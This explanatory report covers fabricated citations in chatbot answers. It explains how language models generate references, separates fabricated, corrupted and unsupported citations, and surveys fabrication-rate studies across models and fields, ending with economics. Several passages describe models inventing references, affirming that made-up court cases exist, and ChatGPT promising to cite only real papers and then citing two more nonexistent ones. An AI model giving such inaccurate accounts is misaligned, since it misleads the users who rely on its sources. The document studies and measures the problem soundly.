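# Fabricated citations in chatbot answers to quantitative questions, in economics and other fields

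## What a fabricated citation is and how a chatbot comes to write one

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work, a court case or a web page that does not exist. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes produce one when a user asks for a fact, an estimate or the solution to a problem, and a source for it. The reference usually looks ordinary, with authors, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers, and the authors and journal are often real. Researchers also use the terms "hallucinated" and "ghost" citations, but they do not all use them in the same way.

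Lawyers learned of the problem early. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the court sanctioned an attorney whose brief cited decisions that ChatGPT had fabricated. Economics and finance are exposed because so many questions in these fields call for a number (an elasticity, a risk premium, a fiscal multiplier) and the paper it comes from.

### How a language model writes a reference

Every chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which developers have tuned on a very large body of text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such rounds. In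 symbols, the model gives a text of *n* tokens the probability

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

and the first stage of training raises this product for the texts in the training data. No factor in it stands for whether a cited work exists. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, compares the process to the autocomplete function of a smartphone, and adds that once a wrong token is in place, the tokens after it tend to stay consistent with the error.

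A closed-book answer is one that the model writes from its parameters alone, including any references, without looking anything up. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as combining tokens that go together in a research field, such as the surname Vaswani and the conference name NeurIPS in machine learning. References follow a rigid template, so the result has the right form. Some closed-book references are correct. If a famous reference appeared thousands of times in the training text, each next token in it is close to certain, and the model reproduces the whole reference. The same process produces both correct and invented references, and they look alike to the reader.

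Suppose a user asks for the price elasticity of demand for petrol (the percentage by which demand changes when the price rises by 1%) and for a source. In a closed-book answer, the model generates the figure token by token, and then a reference that suits the figure. Even if the cited paper exists, the model did not consult it to get the figure.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), examines one invented reference part by part. The reference comes from an experiment reported in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025). In June 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, for six literature reviews on mental disorders. They used plain prompts and added no retrieval step.

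| Field | What GPT-4o wrote | What is real about it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, J. L., Abel, M. R., and Weisz, J. R. | Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers; the other two have published with Schleider |
| Year | 2022 | Fits the volume number |
| Title | Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions | Shares words with titles of the authors' real papers |
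| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | A real journal |
| Volume and pages | 18, 351–378 | Plausible for that journal and year |
| DOI (the identifier that publishers assign to an article) | A string beginning 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy | Begins like the journal's other DOIs, but leads to no publication |

This article does not exist. The probabilities that GPT-4o computed are not public, but the citation fits the mechanism well, because each part is a reasonable guess given the parts before it. With "Schleider" in the text, the names of regular co-authors become likely. Those names and the topic make "single-session interventions" likely. "Current status and future directions" is a stock subtitle for a review, which suits a journal that publishes reviews. The year narrows down the volume. Only the DOI is hard to predict, because no one could work out the digits after the journal's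 prefix from the title.

### Fabricated, corrupted and unsupported

A citation can be wrong without being fabricated. A *corrupted citation* refers to a real work but gets one or more details wrong, such as an author, the year, the journal or the DOI. An *unsupported citation* refers to a real work that does not say what the writer cites it for. A search of bibliographic databases will expose most fabricated citations, and the corrupted ones too if the searcher compares every field. Finding an unsupported citation requires reading the source.

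Some fabricated citations are easy to spot. Ansari examined 100 references that the detection company GPTZero had flagged in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. One of those references lists John Smith and Jane Doe as its authors. The distinction between fabricated and corrupted citations is much less clear, and studies draw it differently.

A citation can pair a real title with the wrong authors. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley describes a published article that cites a 2017 *Diabetes* paper on growing human fat cells from stem cells and credits it to Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur. Anne-Claire Guénantin and others wrote that paper. Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur did publish together, but in *Cell* in 2007 and on a different subject. (Morley works for Grounded AI, which sells a citation checker, but anyone can look this example up.) The title, volume and first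 page all match the *Diabetes* paper, so the citation is corrupted. The software that Xu and colleagues built would pass it as valid because it compares only titles. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real if they could find a publication that closely matched both the title and the authors, so this citation fails their rule, read strictly.

Ansari's title refers to 100 fabricated citations, but Ansari classifies 27 of them as mixtures of real and false details. One of the 27 cites a real paper but omits two authors, adds another and names the wrong conference, so this report calls it corrupted. Another lists nine power engineers who published a paper together in 2020, but gives a title, volume, issue and page range that don't belong to that paper. Searching for the authors finds the real paper, although searching for the title finds nothing. The nine names and the year are probably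 enough to identify one work, so "corrupted" is narrowly the better label.

A DOI alone does not show whether a citation is fabricated. Morley found a reference to a 2020 article on thyroid nodules that does not appear to exist as cited. The citation is fabricated, although its DOI opens a different article. He also found a real dental trial cited with a DOI that does not work. That citation is corrupted, possibly by a simple typing error. In the reviews that GPT-4o wrote for Linardon and colleagues, 33 fabricated references came with a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A reader who checks only that the link opens a genuine journal page will be wrongly reassured. Among the references to real works, the DOI was the field most often wrong, with errors in 51 of 135 DOIs compared with 21 of 141 author lists.

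Naddaf and Quill open their feature with the case of Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who works on spotting fabricated papers. Early in 2026, he learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him, but he did not recognise the reference. The citing paper, *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026), credits Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov with a 2021 article in *Nature* on "tortured phrases". The reference has the right authors and year, but it omits the second half of the title and names the wrong journal, and its DOI did not lead to the work. Many papers exist as both a preprint and a journal article, and either version can be cited, but *Tortured phrases* (2021) was only ever a preprint. Duane told *Nature* that the reference was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion",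 and the dental journal corrected it in March.

The label is accurate but incomplete, because the citation is unsupported as well as corrupted. One paragraph after warning readers that ChatGPT can fabricate sources, Duane and colleagues cite the preprint for the statement that ChatGPT, in sustainability assessments, may overlook less-cited datasets or leave out whole categories of environmental information. The preprint is about published articles in which strange synonyms replace standard terms, such as "work process motor" for "workflow engine". Cabanac and his co-authors posted it in July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Correcting the details in the reference list would not make the preprint support the statement.

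Web pages can vanish, so a dead link does not prove that a citation was fabricated. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They call a link stale if the archive holds a copy from any date and hallucinated if it holds none. A stale link is not a fabricated citation, because the page once existed, and the citation need not be corrupted either if the address was right at the time. The archive doesn't have every page that ever existed, so some links count as hallucinated only because no crawler visited them. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, partly because they exclude pages that block automated visits. But their own audit found 99.7% of those pages live, so excluding them hides very few dead links, while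 the gaps in the archive inflate the count.

### What changes when the model can search

A search-enabled model can query the web or a database while it writes an answer. The software adds the results, typically page titles, addresses and extracts, to the text from which the model computes its next token. The model still generates one token at a time, but that text may now contain the correct names and title, which makes copying them by far the most likely continuation.

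A chatbot with search switched on may also not search at all. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 real papers. Each model had search switched on and had to write a complete reference for each paper when given its title and first author. The references were in BibTeX, a standard file format for bibliographies. GPT-5 drew on a median of 50 sources per reference, Claude on 10 and Gemini on 8. But GPT-5 wrote 49 of its references without searching, 48 of them for highly cited papers. It got 85% of the fields in those 49 right from its parameters alone.

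A chatbot that can search may still get a reference wrong. Only about half of all the references in Rao and Callison-Burch's test were right in every field. They separate values that have no source from values that belong to another real record, such as *Physical Review A* for a paper that appeared in *Physical Review Letters*. Both kinds of error mostly produce a corrupted citation. Their prompts always named a real paper, so the experiment does not measure how often a search-enabled model invents a whole work when a user asks an open question.

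Deep research agents search in many steps and write long reports with dozens of links. Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent working across many pages may blend their addresses into a plausible one that never existed, but they couldn't check this without access to the systems' internals. The dead links they found are a clue to which systems had fetched real pages. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, meaning the page had once existed, as one would expect from a search index that is partly out of date. None of the dead links from GPT-4.1 with search were stale, but there were only about 18 of them.

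### Wrong references before chatbots

People made citation errors long before chatbots did. In *Read before you cite!*, a 2002 preprint, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied the misprints in some 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper. They counted 196 misprints but only 45 distinct ones, and one wrong page number occurred 78 times. They attributed the repetition to authors copying references, misprints included, from other papers' lists. Suppose that everyone who made a new misprint had consulted the original and everyone who repeated an old one had not. The share of citers who consulted the paper is then roughly 45/196, or 23%, which is an upper bound because copiers can add misprints of their own. More careful versions of the model give 22% and 17%. Their argument is slightly weaker than they present it, because they count 10,000 possible misprints of a four-digit page number, and only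 36 are possible if one digit is wrong. Even so, 78 identical errors point to copying. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury report an older finding by Hoerman and Nowicke about a passage by Ortega that Cole and Cole had distorted when quoting it. Of seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the passage, six repeated every distortion.

Citations to a non-existent work can spread even without a chatbot. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) found 398 citations to "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, in the Web of Science database. The publisher Elsevier had invented the article to show authors how to format a reference. Nearly 90% of the citing papers were conference papers, and Harzing concluded that their authors had most likely filled in a template and forgotten to delete the example.

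A wrong reference, even one to a work that does not exist, therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote it. One of Ansari's 100 references is to a computer-vision paper that does not exist, and an early version of an unrelated preprint by Beltran and colleagues contained exactly the same reference. Ansari suspects that a language model learned it from that preprint, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it by hand.

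## How fabrication rates are measured, and what they are across models and fields

In an experiment, researchers know that a chatbot wrote the references because they requested them from it, but they still have to find out whether the cited works exist. They run an *existence check*, a search of bibliographic databases for a work that matches the reference. If the search finds nothing, the reference is *unmatched*. Most unmatched references from a chatbot are fabricated, but some refer to works that the databases don't list, and others to real works whose titles the chatbot got badly wrong. The *fabrication rate* is the share of checked references that are fabricated, and it depends on how the researchers treat these exceptions.

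A few people can check a few hundred references by hand, but Xu and colleagues had more than 300,000, so they wrote a program called CiteVerifier to check them.

### One reference through CiteVerifier

A paper at IJCAI 2021, an AI conference, cites Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane for "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", in the proceedings of IJCAI 2019. To check this citation, CiteVerifier first splits it into authors, title, venue and year using GROBID, an open-source parser for scholarly documents. It then looks up the title in a local store of references it has already checked. If the title isn't there, it searches DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and Google Scholar, and then the open web, which may have recent preprints and technical reports. If every search fails, the parser may have garbled the title, so a language model (Qwen3-Flash) extracts the details again and the program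 repeats the searches.

CiteVerifier compares the titles that come back with the cited title. It uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The usual way to convert the distance into a similarity score is

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer title

The best score among the candidates settles the matter. Above 0.9 the program calls the reference valid, and otherwise invalid.

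DBLP and Google Scholar return no results for the Kenny and Keane title. The real paper is "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", plus a ten-word subtitle. The full title has 150 characters and the cited title has 42. Turning the cited title into the real one takes at least 108 insertions, so their similarity cannot exceed 1 − 108/150, or 0.28. CiteVerifier would therefore reject this reference even if a search returned the right paper. Xu's team found the paper only after a long manual search. Its authors and conference match the citation, so the citation is a corrupted reference to a real paper. It appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

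A threshold of 0.9 tolerates a difference of one or two words in a long title. Xu and colleagues justify it by noting that 50.3% of model-generated references score 0.9 or less, compared with only 0.4% of references from published papers, where low scores come mostly from scanning errors, hyphenation and typos. The threshold clearly suits published references but is less natural for generated ones, whose scores rise gradually with no gap at 0.9. A stricter or looser threshold would therefore change the measured rate.

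### False alarms and misses

A checker can reject a reference to a real work (a false alarm) or accept a reference to a work that does not exist (a miss). CiteVerifier can miss fabricated references because it compares only titles. "Digital Libraries" and "Numerical Linear Algebra" were among the titles that passed most often in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, and a reference with either title would pass regardless of which authors the model listed. A 100-character title can also differ from a real one by nine characters and still pass, so changing "men" to "women", a difference of two characters, would not be caught.

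Xu and colleagues checked 800 of the program's verdicts on generated references by hand. All 400 of the accepted references were valid, and 392 of the 400 rejected ones were invalid. The other eight were real works that the program had wrongly rejected: four sources that were not papers, three poorly indexed works and one work from outside the field. Scaled up to the whole benchmark, the program would have wrongly rejected about 3,300 of about 168,000 real works, or 2%.

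A false-alarm rate of 2% does little harm when half of the references are fabricated. It does a lot when few are. Let *p* be the true fabrication rate, *s* the share of fabricated references that the checker catches, and *f* the share of real references that it wrongly rejects. Then

measured rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

A checker that catches every fabricated reference (*s* = 1) but also rejects 2% of the real ones overstates the fabrication rate, especially when fabrication is rare. If 5,000 of 10,000 references are fabricated, the checker rejects those 5,000 and 100 real ones, so the measured rate is 51% instead of 50%. If only 100 are fabricated, it rejects those and 198 real ones. The measured rate is then about 3% instead of 1%, and about two of every three rejected references are real.

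Solving the equation for *p*, the true rate, corrects the error only if *f* is accurate. If the measured rate is 3%, the true rate is about 1% when *f* is 2%, and about 2% when *f* is 1%. As models improve, the measured rate depends more on the checker's errors and less on how often the models fabricate. When Xu and colleagues ran CiteVerifier on published papers, where fabricated references are rare, it flagged 2,530 references, but people could confirm only 603 as untraceable.

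Automated checks can also mistake working links for dead ones. In Rao and colleagues' tests of search-enabled models, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, which blocks rapid automated requests. Spot checks by hand showed that the Reddit pages opened normally, so the researchers counted them as live and reported that 8.5% of the model's links were dead. With the automated results alone, the figure would have been 26.7%.

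### Thirteen models and forty fields of computer science

For their benchmark, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 fields of computer science. In each prompt, they named a field and an example paper and requested exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references in a fixed data format. They also forbade empty lists and apologies. These rules prohibited *abstention*, which means answering "I don't know" or giving fewer references than requested.

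Xu and colleagues report requesting 375,440 references, although the design they describe would give 374,400. They could extract 331,809 from the answers, and 50.29% of those failed the check. They count every failure as fabricated, so their rates also include corrupted citations with badly mangled titles.

| Model | All requests | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 14.23% | 14.68% | 13.78% |
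| GLM-4.5 | 21.25% | 21.20% | 21.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.84% | 21.43% | 22.25% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.52% | 23.83% | 23.21% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 41.86% | 42.28% | 41.45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.84% | 44.22% | 47.50% |
| GPT-5 | 50.92% | 42.54% | 58.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.47% | 59.67% | 59.26% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 71.90% | 75.77% | 68.12% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 78.64% | 75.78% | 94.50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.98% | 80.26% | 79.70% |
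| Phi-4 | 87.47% | 87.47% | 87.48% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.93% | 95.27% | 94.59% |

DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 did best and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B did worst. Xu and colleagues switched on a search setting for half of the requests to each, and it made almost no difference to either. This is weak evidence about search, because the setting may not have worked. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many developers, and Xu and colleagues warn that its settings may not activate a developer's own search tools. They also switched on step-by-step reasoning for the same requests, so the two effects can't be separated. GPT-5 did much worse with both switched on, which is hard to explain if it was looking papers up. The table is best read as a test of answers given without search, or something close to it.

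Hunyuan's rate covers only the 62.9% of its answers that were in the required format.

References that the models dated to recent years were more likely to be invented. Of those dated to 2000, 27.61% failed the check, and the share rises steadily to 98.75% for 2025. These are the dates the models wrote, since a work that doesn't exist has no real date. The 2025 figure is less surprising given that hardly any of these models can have seen many papers from that year in training, but the rise begins long before then. A prompt asking for recent work will therefore produce a higher fabrication rate than one that leaves the date open.

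Xu and colleagues also repeated their requests and measured how often the same titles came back, using a score of 1 minus the ratio of unique titles to total references. DeepSeek and GPT-5 both repeated invalid references less often than valid ones. DeepSeek scored 0.58 for valid references and 0.23 for invalid ones, while GPT-5 scored 0.51 and 0.04.

#### Differences between fields

Averaged over the 13 models, the failure rate ranges from 28.80% in computation and language to 80.19% in digital libraries. The two categories closest to economics are both above the overall average, with computer science and game theory at 64.04% and computational engineering, finance and science at 60.58%. The choice of model can matter more than the field. In hardware architecture, 99.2% of Grok's references failed, compared with 8.6% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's own failure rate ranged from 2.6% in computer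 vision to 52.5% in the catch-all category "other computer science".

Some of these gaps may come from the example papers in the prompts. In artificial intelligence, all of Grok's references failed, and a manual check showed that Grok had mostly assembled them from parts of the examples. In the category "general literature", the most frequent valid reference was a well-known machine-learning paper on generating images, which suggests that the models were responding to something other than the name of the field. Different examples might change the order of the fields.

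Rao and colleagues compared 32 academic and professional fields by asking three search-enabled models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2,177 questions written by experts. Dead links made up 5.4% of links in business and 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate varied more, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. These figures include links to pages that once existed, so they are not fabrication rates. The ranking of fields may also partly reflect how quickly pages disappear in each one. The range is still far narrower than in computer science, where the models were mostly citing from memory. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compares ten models across four academic domains and includes prompts that do not ask for references.

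### From ChatGPT's first year to GPT-4o

The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In April 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models long since replaced by newer ones, to write papers of about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources each. The 42 topics were typical of first-year student papers, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They searched for each of the 636 cited works in databases and on publishers' websites, and counted a work as real if both the title and the authors matched or nearly matched. By this rule, 55% of GPT-3.5's 222 references and 18% of GPT-4's 414 were fabricated.

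Those two averages conceal big differences between types of publication.

| Type of work cited | GPT-3.5 (number cited) | GPT-4 (number cited) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 73% (128) | 18% (255) |
| Books | 23% (78) | 8% (126) |
| Book chapters | 70% (10) | 70% (23) |
| Websites | 50% (6) | 10% (10) |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on articles and books but not on chapters, though there were only 33 chapters in all. Among references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error. One paper written by GPT-3.5 included a note that its bibliography entries were samples and did not represent actual sources.

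Walters and Wilder list six earlier studies of ChatGPT, five in medicine and one in geography. Fabrication rates in those studies range from 17% to 94%, though the 94% comes from only 18 references.

Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, set a harder task. A systematic review collects every study on a question that meets stated criteria. The researchers took the criteria from 11 published reviews of treatments for the rotator cuff, a group of muscles and tendons in the shoulder. In July 2023, they gave these criteria to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, and asked for trials that met them. They called a reference hallucinated if two of three details (title, first author and year) were wrong. By this rule, 39.6% of GPT-3.5's references were hallucinated, as were 28.6% of GPT-4's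 and 91.4% of Bard's. The rule also counts some corrupted citations as hallucinated, such as a real title with the wrong first author and year. The researchers tried each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept the longer answer, which may have pushed the rates up.

Most of the real references were also of little use for the task, since only 13 of GPT-3.5's 139 references and 16 of GPT-4's 119 appeared in the original reviews.

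For law, the figure that people usually quote, that chatbots hallucinate between 58% and 88% of the time, comes from *Large Legal Fictions* by Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024). It is the rate of wrong answers to questions about real cases, not a fabrication rate. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts and asked four models, since superseded, direct questions such as which court decided the case, who wrote the majority opinion and whether the court affirmed or reversed. GPT-4 answered 58% of the questions wrongly and Llama 2 answered 88% wrongly. Only two of the tasks asked for a reference, one for the citation of a named case and the other for a precedent that the opinion cites. A refusal to answer counted as correct behaviour, or at least not as a hallucination.

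In one of Dahl's tasks, the researchers asked models whether a named case existed. The models tended to say yes, so they scored well on real cases, but they also tended to say yes to cases the researchers had made up. A lawyer therefore can't rely on one of these models to confirm its own citation.

GPT-4o wrote six reviews for Linardon and colleagues in June 2025, and 35 of the 176 references in them (19.9%) were fabricated. The rate was 6% for major depressive disorder (4 of 68), 28% for binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48). The researchers chose these disorders because they differ in how much research and public attention they receive, and depression receives by far the most.

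The researchers expected narrower questions to produce higher fabrication rates, but the evidence is mixed. For binge eating disorder, the rate was 17% in a general overview and 46% in a review of digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder, it fell from 32% in the overview to 24% in the narrower review, a difference well within chance. GPT-4o wrote only one review for each combination of disorder and question. The statistical tests treat the references within a review as independent, which they probably aren't, so even the binge eating result could partly reflect one unusually bad review. The gap between depression and the other two disorders is more convincing because it appears in both kinds of review.

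References to real works were also less accurate for the least-studied disorder. For depression, 41 of 64 had no errors, but for body dysmorphic disorder only 10 of 34 did. (The abstract gives 20 of 34, but the detailed results add up to 10.)

### Models released in 2026

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it, with a DOI or an identifier from the medical database PubMed. The 26 models came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and none had web search. The researchers ran the tests in April and July 2026 and classified 24,518 responses.

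They searched for every title in four indexes and required a similarity of at least 0.90, calculated with a different formula from CiteVerifier's. People then checked each candidate match and removed any that were to a different paper. A response counted as fabricated if its title matched nothing. If the title matched a real paper, the response was "verifiable" when an identifier led to that paper and a "partial match" when none did. Models could also decline.

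In this closed-book test, 55.4% of responses across all 26 models were fabricated, meaning they named papers that the researchers could not find. The five models first released in 2026 did better on average, with 35.3% of responses fabricated (95% confidence interval 29.2% to 41.8%), but only 31.8% of their responses were right in every field.

Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral. Model size seems to matter, since wherever a developer supplied several sizes, the smallest model had the lowest share of verifiable references. For Meta's Llama 4, that share was 2.2% for the smaller Scout and 36.5% for Maverick.

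Claude Opus 4.8's overall fabrication rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, saying that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. The overall rate measures how often a request ends in a made-up reference, but someone who already has a reference from the model needs the 21.3% figure. Among the models that almost never declined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 13.0%.

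The choice of passages may have made the task harder than it is in everyday use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself fabricated, so there may be no real paper that fits. These 50 came from the researchers' earlier audit of published papers. Topaz and colleagues adjusted their results to the planned mix of 50 and 19 passages and found little change, but we can't tell from this whether the fabrication rate was lower for the 19 ordinary passages.

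Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested the ordinary paid web versions of three chatbots on 10 March 2026, with search disabled. They asked for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care (the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes) and told the models not to fabricate. Two specialists scored the references without knowing which model had produced them.

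| Model | Any error | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

Within this one specialty, Grok fabricated none of its ten references on dangerously raised pressure in the skull and nine of its ten on a type of brain haemorrhage. Figures based on ten references are rough, but they show that a model's average is a poor guide to how it will do on the next question. References from the same answer also tend to be real or fabricated together. After accounting for this, Seifi and Seyfi could not rule out chance as the reason for the gap between Grok's 50% and GPT-5.3's 27%.

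The share of a model's references that are fabricated can fall while the number of fabricated references per answer rises, if the model cites more works. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared newer and older models on research-level mathematics without internet access. The 2026 models (DeepSeek V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5) cited far more works than their 2025 predecessors, so the number of fabricated references per answer rose in all four pairs of models, several-fold in three of them, even where the fabricated share did not rise.

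### Why the figures do not form a ranking

Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rate in the test by Topaz and colleagues depended heavily on what counted as an error. In the same set of responses, the model gave a title that matched no paper 13.0% of the time, failed to give a real paper with a working identifier 23.4% of the time, and failed to get every detail right 80.1% of the time. Most of the failures in the last group occurred because it gave the real first author but made up the others. The last two figures include the few requests that it declined.

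Fabrication rates also depend on how people use a model. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the chatbot's default version with questions from orthopaedic guidelines and found 195 fabricated references among 2,736, a rate of 7.13%. Xu and colleagues measured 50.92% for GPT-5. The orthopaedic researchers warn against comparing their figure even with the 7.9% an earlier team reported for GPT-4o mini on a similar task, because the prompts, guidelines, accounts and browsing conditions differed.

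| Study | Models and date | Task | Search | What counts as an error | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, April 2023 | Write a short paper with at least five sources | None | No work matches title and authors | 222 and 414 references | 55% and 18% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, July 2023 | List trials that meet a review's criteria | Default chatbots | Two of title, first author and year wrong | 139, 119 and 104 references | 39.6%, 28.6% and 91.4% |
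| Dahl and colleagues | Four models from 2023 | Answer questions about real court cases | None | Wrong answer | Over 200,000 queries per model | 58% to 88% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o, June 2025 | Write a review with at least 20 citations | No retrieval step added | No work closely matches title and authors | 176 references | 19.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models from December 2024 to September 2025 | Give an exact number of references in a field | Setting on for half of the requests | No title scores above 0.9 | 331,809 references | 14.23% to 94.93% |
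| Rao and colleagues | Ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 | Answer research questions with links | On | Dead link with no archived copy | 296 to 11,309 links per system | 3.0% to 13.3% |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | Answer questions from orthopaedic guidelines | Default chatbot | Fabricated reference | 2,736 references | 7.13% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, March 2026 | Give ten references from 2020 or later | Off | No such work exists | 100 references per model | 27%, 8% and 50% |
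| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models, April and July 2026 | Supply the missing reference in a passage | None | No indexed paper matches the title | 24,518 responses | 10.2% to 98.4% |

GPT-4o may well be a better model than GPT-4, even though its rate in the last column is higher (19.9% in 2025, against 18% for GPT-4 in 2023). The two studies are more alike than most, with similar prompts and nearly the same definition of a real work, but they set different tasks. Walters and Wilder asked for five sources on broad topics and let GPT-4 cite books, which it rarely invented. Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for four times as many references, preferably from the previous ten years, on specialised medical subjects.

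The number of references can also overstate the size of a sample. In Xu's benchmark, GPT-5's usable answers contained 28,366 references, but the margin of error for GPT-5 is 2.36 percentage points either way. One would expect a margin of about that size from some 1,720 independent observations, which is roughly the number of usable answers GPT-5 gave. By the same logic, Linardon's 176 references may amount to far fewer independent observations, because they come from only six answers.

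The ranking of developers changes from one test to another. DeepSeek-V3.1 came first in Xu's benchmark, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. In the biomedical test, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 45.4% of responses, compared with 76.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two tests differ in subject, in the version of Claude and in whether they required an identifier, and any of these differences could explain the reversal.

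## Fabrication rates in economics and finance

Economists noticed invented references within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In January 2023, Joy Buchanan, an economist at Samford University, and Will Hickman published *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist* on the group blog Economist Writing Every Day. They had asked ChatGPT how experimental economists measure attitudes to risk. The answer sounded decent, but only one of its references seemed both accurate and relevant. Another was to a real paper on a different subject. ChatGPT also credited Charles Plott with "An Experimental Investigation of Competitive Market Behavior", apparently a garbled version of Vernon Smith's "An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior".

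Buchanan and Hickman also asked whether price bubbles depend on how perishable an asset is. ChatGPT cited two papers that do not exist. When they pointed this out, the next answer contained an apology, a promise to use only existing papers, and citations to two more papers that do not exist.

### Prompts from every JEL category

To quantify the problem, Buchanan and Olga Shapoval wrote three prompts of increasing specificity for every category in the JEL codes, the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification of economics into topics and subtopics. They ran the prompts on GPT-3.5, which was then the free version of ChatGPT. Stephen Hill joined them for the published article, which adds the same prompts on GPT-4, which was then the paid version. *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (2023), on Economist Writing Every Day, gives examples of the prompts.

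| Level | Subject of the prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A whole JEL category | "a summary of work in JEL category A" |
| 2 | A well-known topic within a category | "the Technological Change in developing countries" |
| 3 | A more specific topic | "the change in the car industry with the rising supply of electric vehicles" |

All three examples set a limit of ten sentences and asked for "citations from published papers".

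Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) report in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations* that more than 30% of the references from GPT-3.5 did not exist. Buchanan's summary, *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, puts the figure for GPT-4 at over 20%. For both models, the share of real references fell as the prompts became more specific. Only 57% of GPT-4's references were real for level 3 prompts, and neither model reached 90% at any level.

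If each level produced about the same number of references, GPT-4 invented them roughly two to four times as often on the specific topics (level 3) as on the broader ones (levels 1 and 2). It invented 43% of references at level 3 and between 20% and 30% overall, so the average for levels 1 and 2 was at most 23%. That average was also above 10%, because at every level fewer than 90% of the references were real.

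The sample was probably small. The JEL scheme has 20 lettered categories, so three prompts for each would make 60 short answers per model, 20 of them at level 3. Neither the article's abstract nor Buchanan's posts give the number of references or explain how the team checked whether a paper existed. Even with 100 statistically independent references at level 3, the margin of error around 57% would be about ten percentage points either way. It is also unclear whether the team counted a real paper with the wrong journal or year as nonexistent, so the rates may include some corrupted citations.

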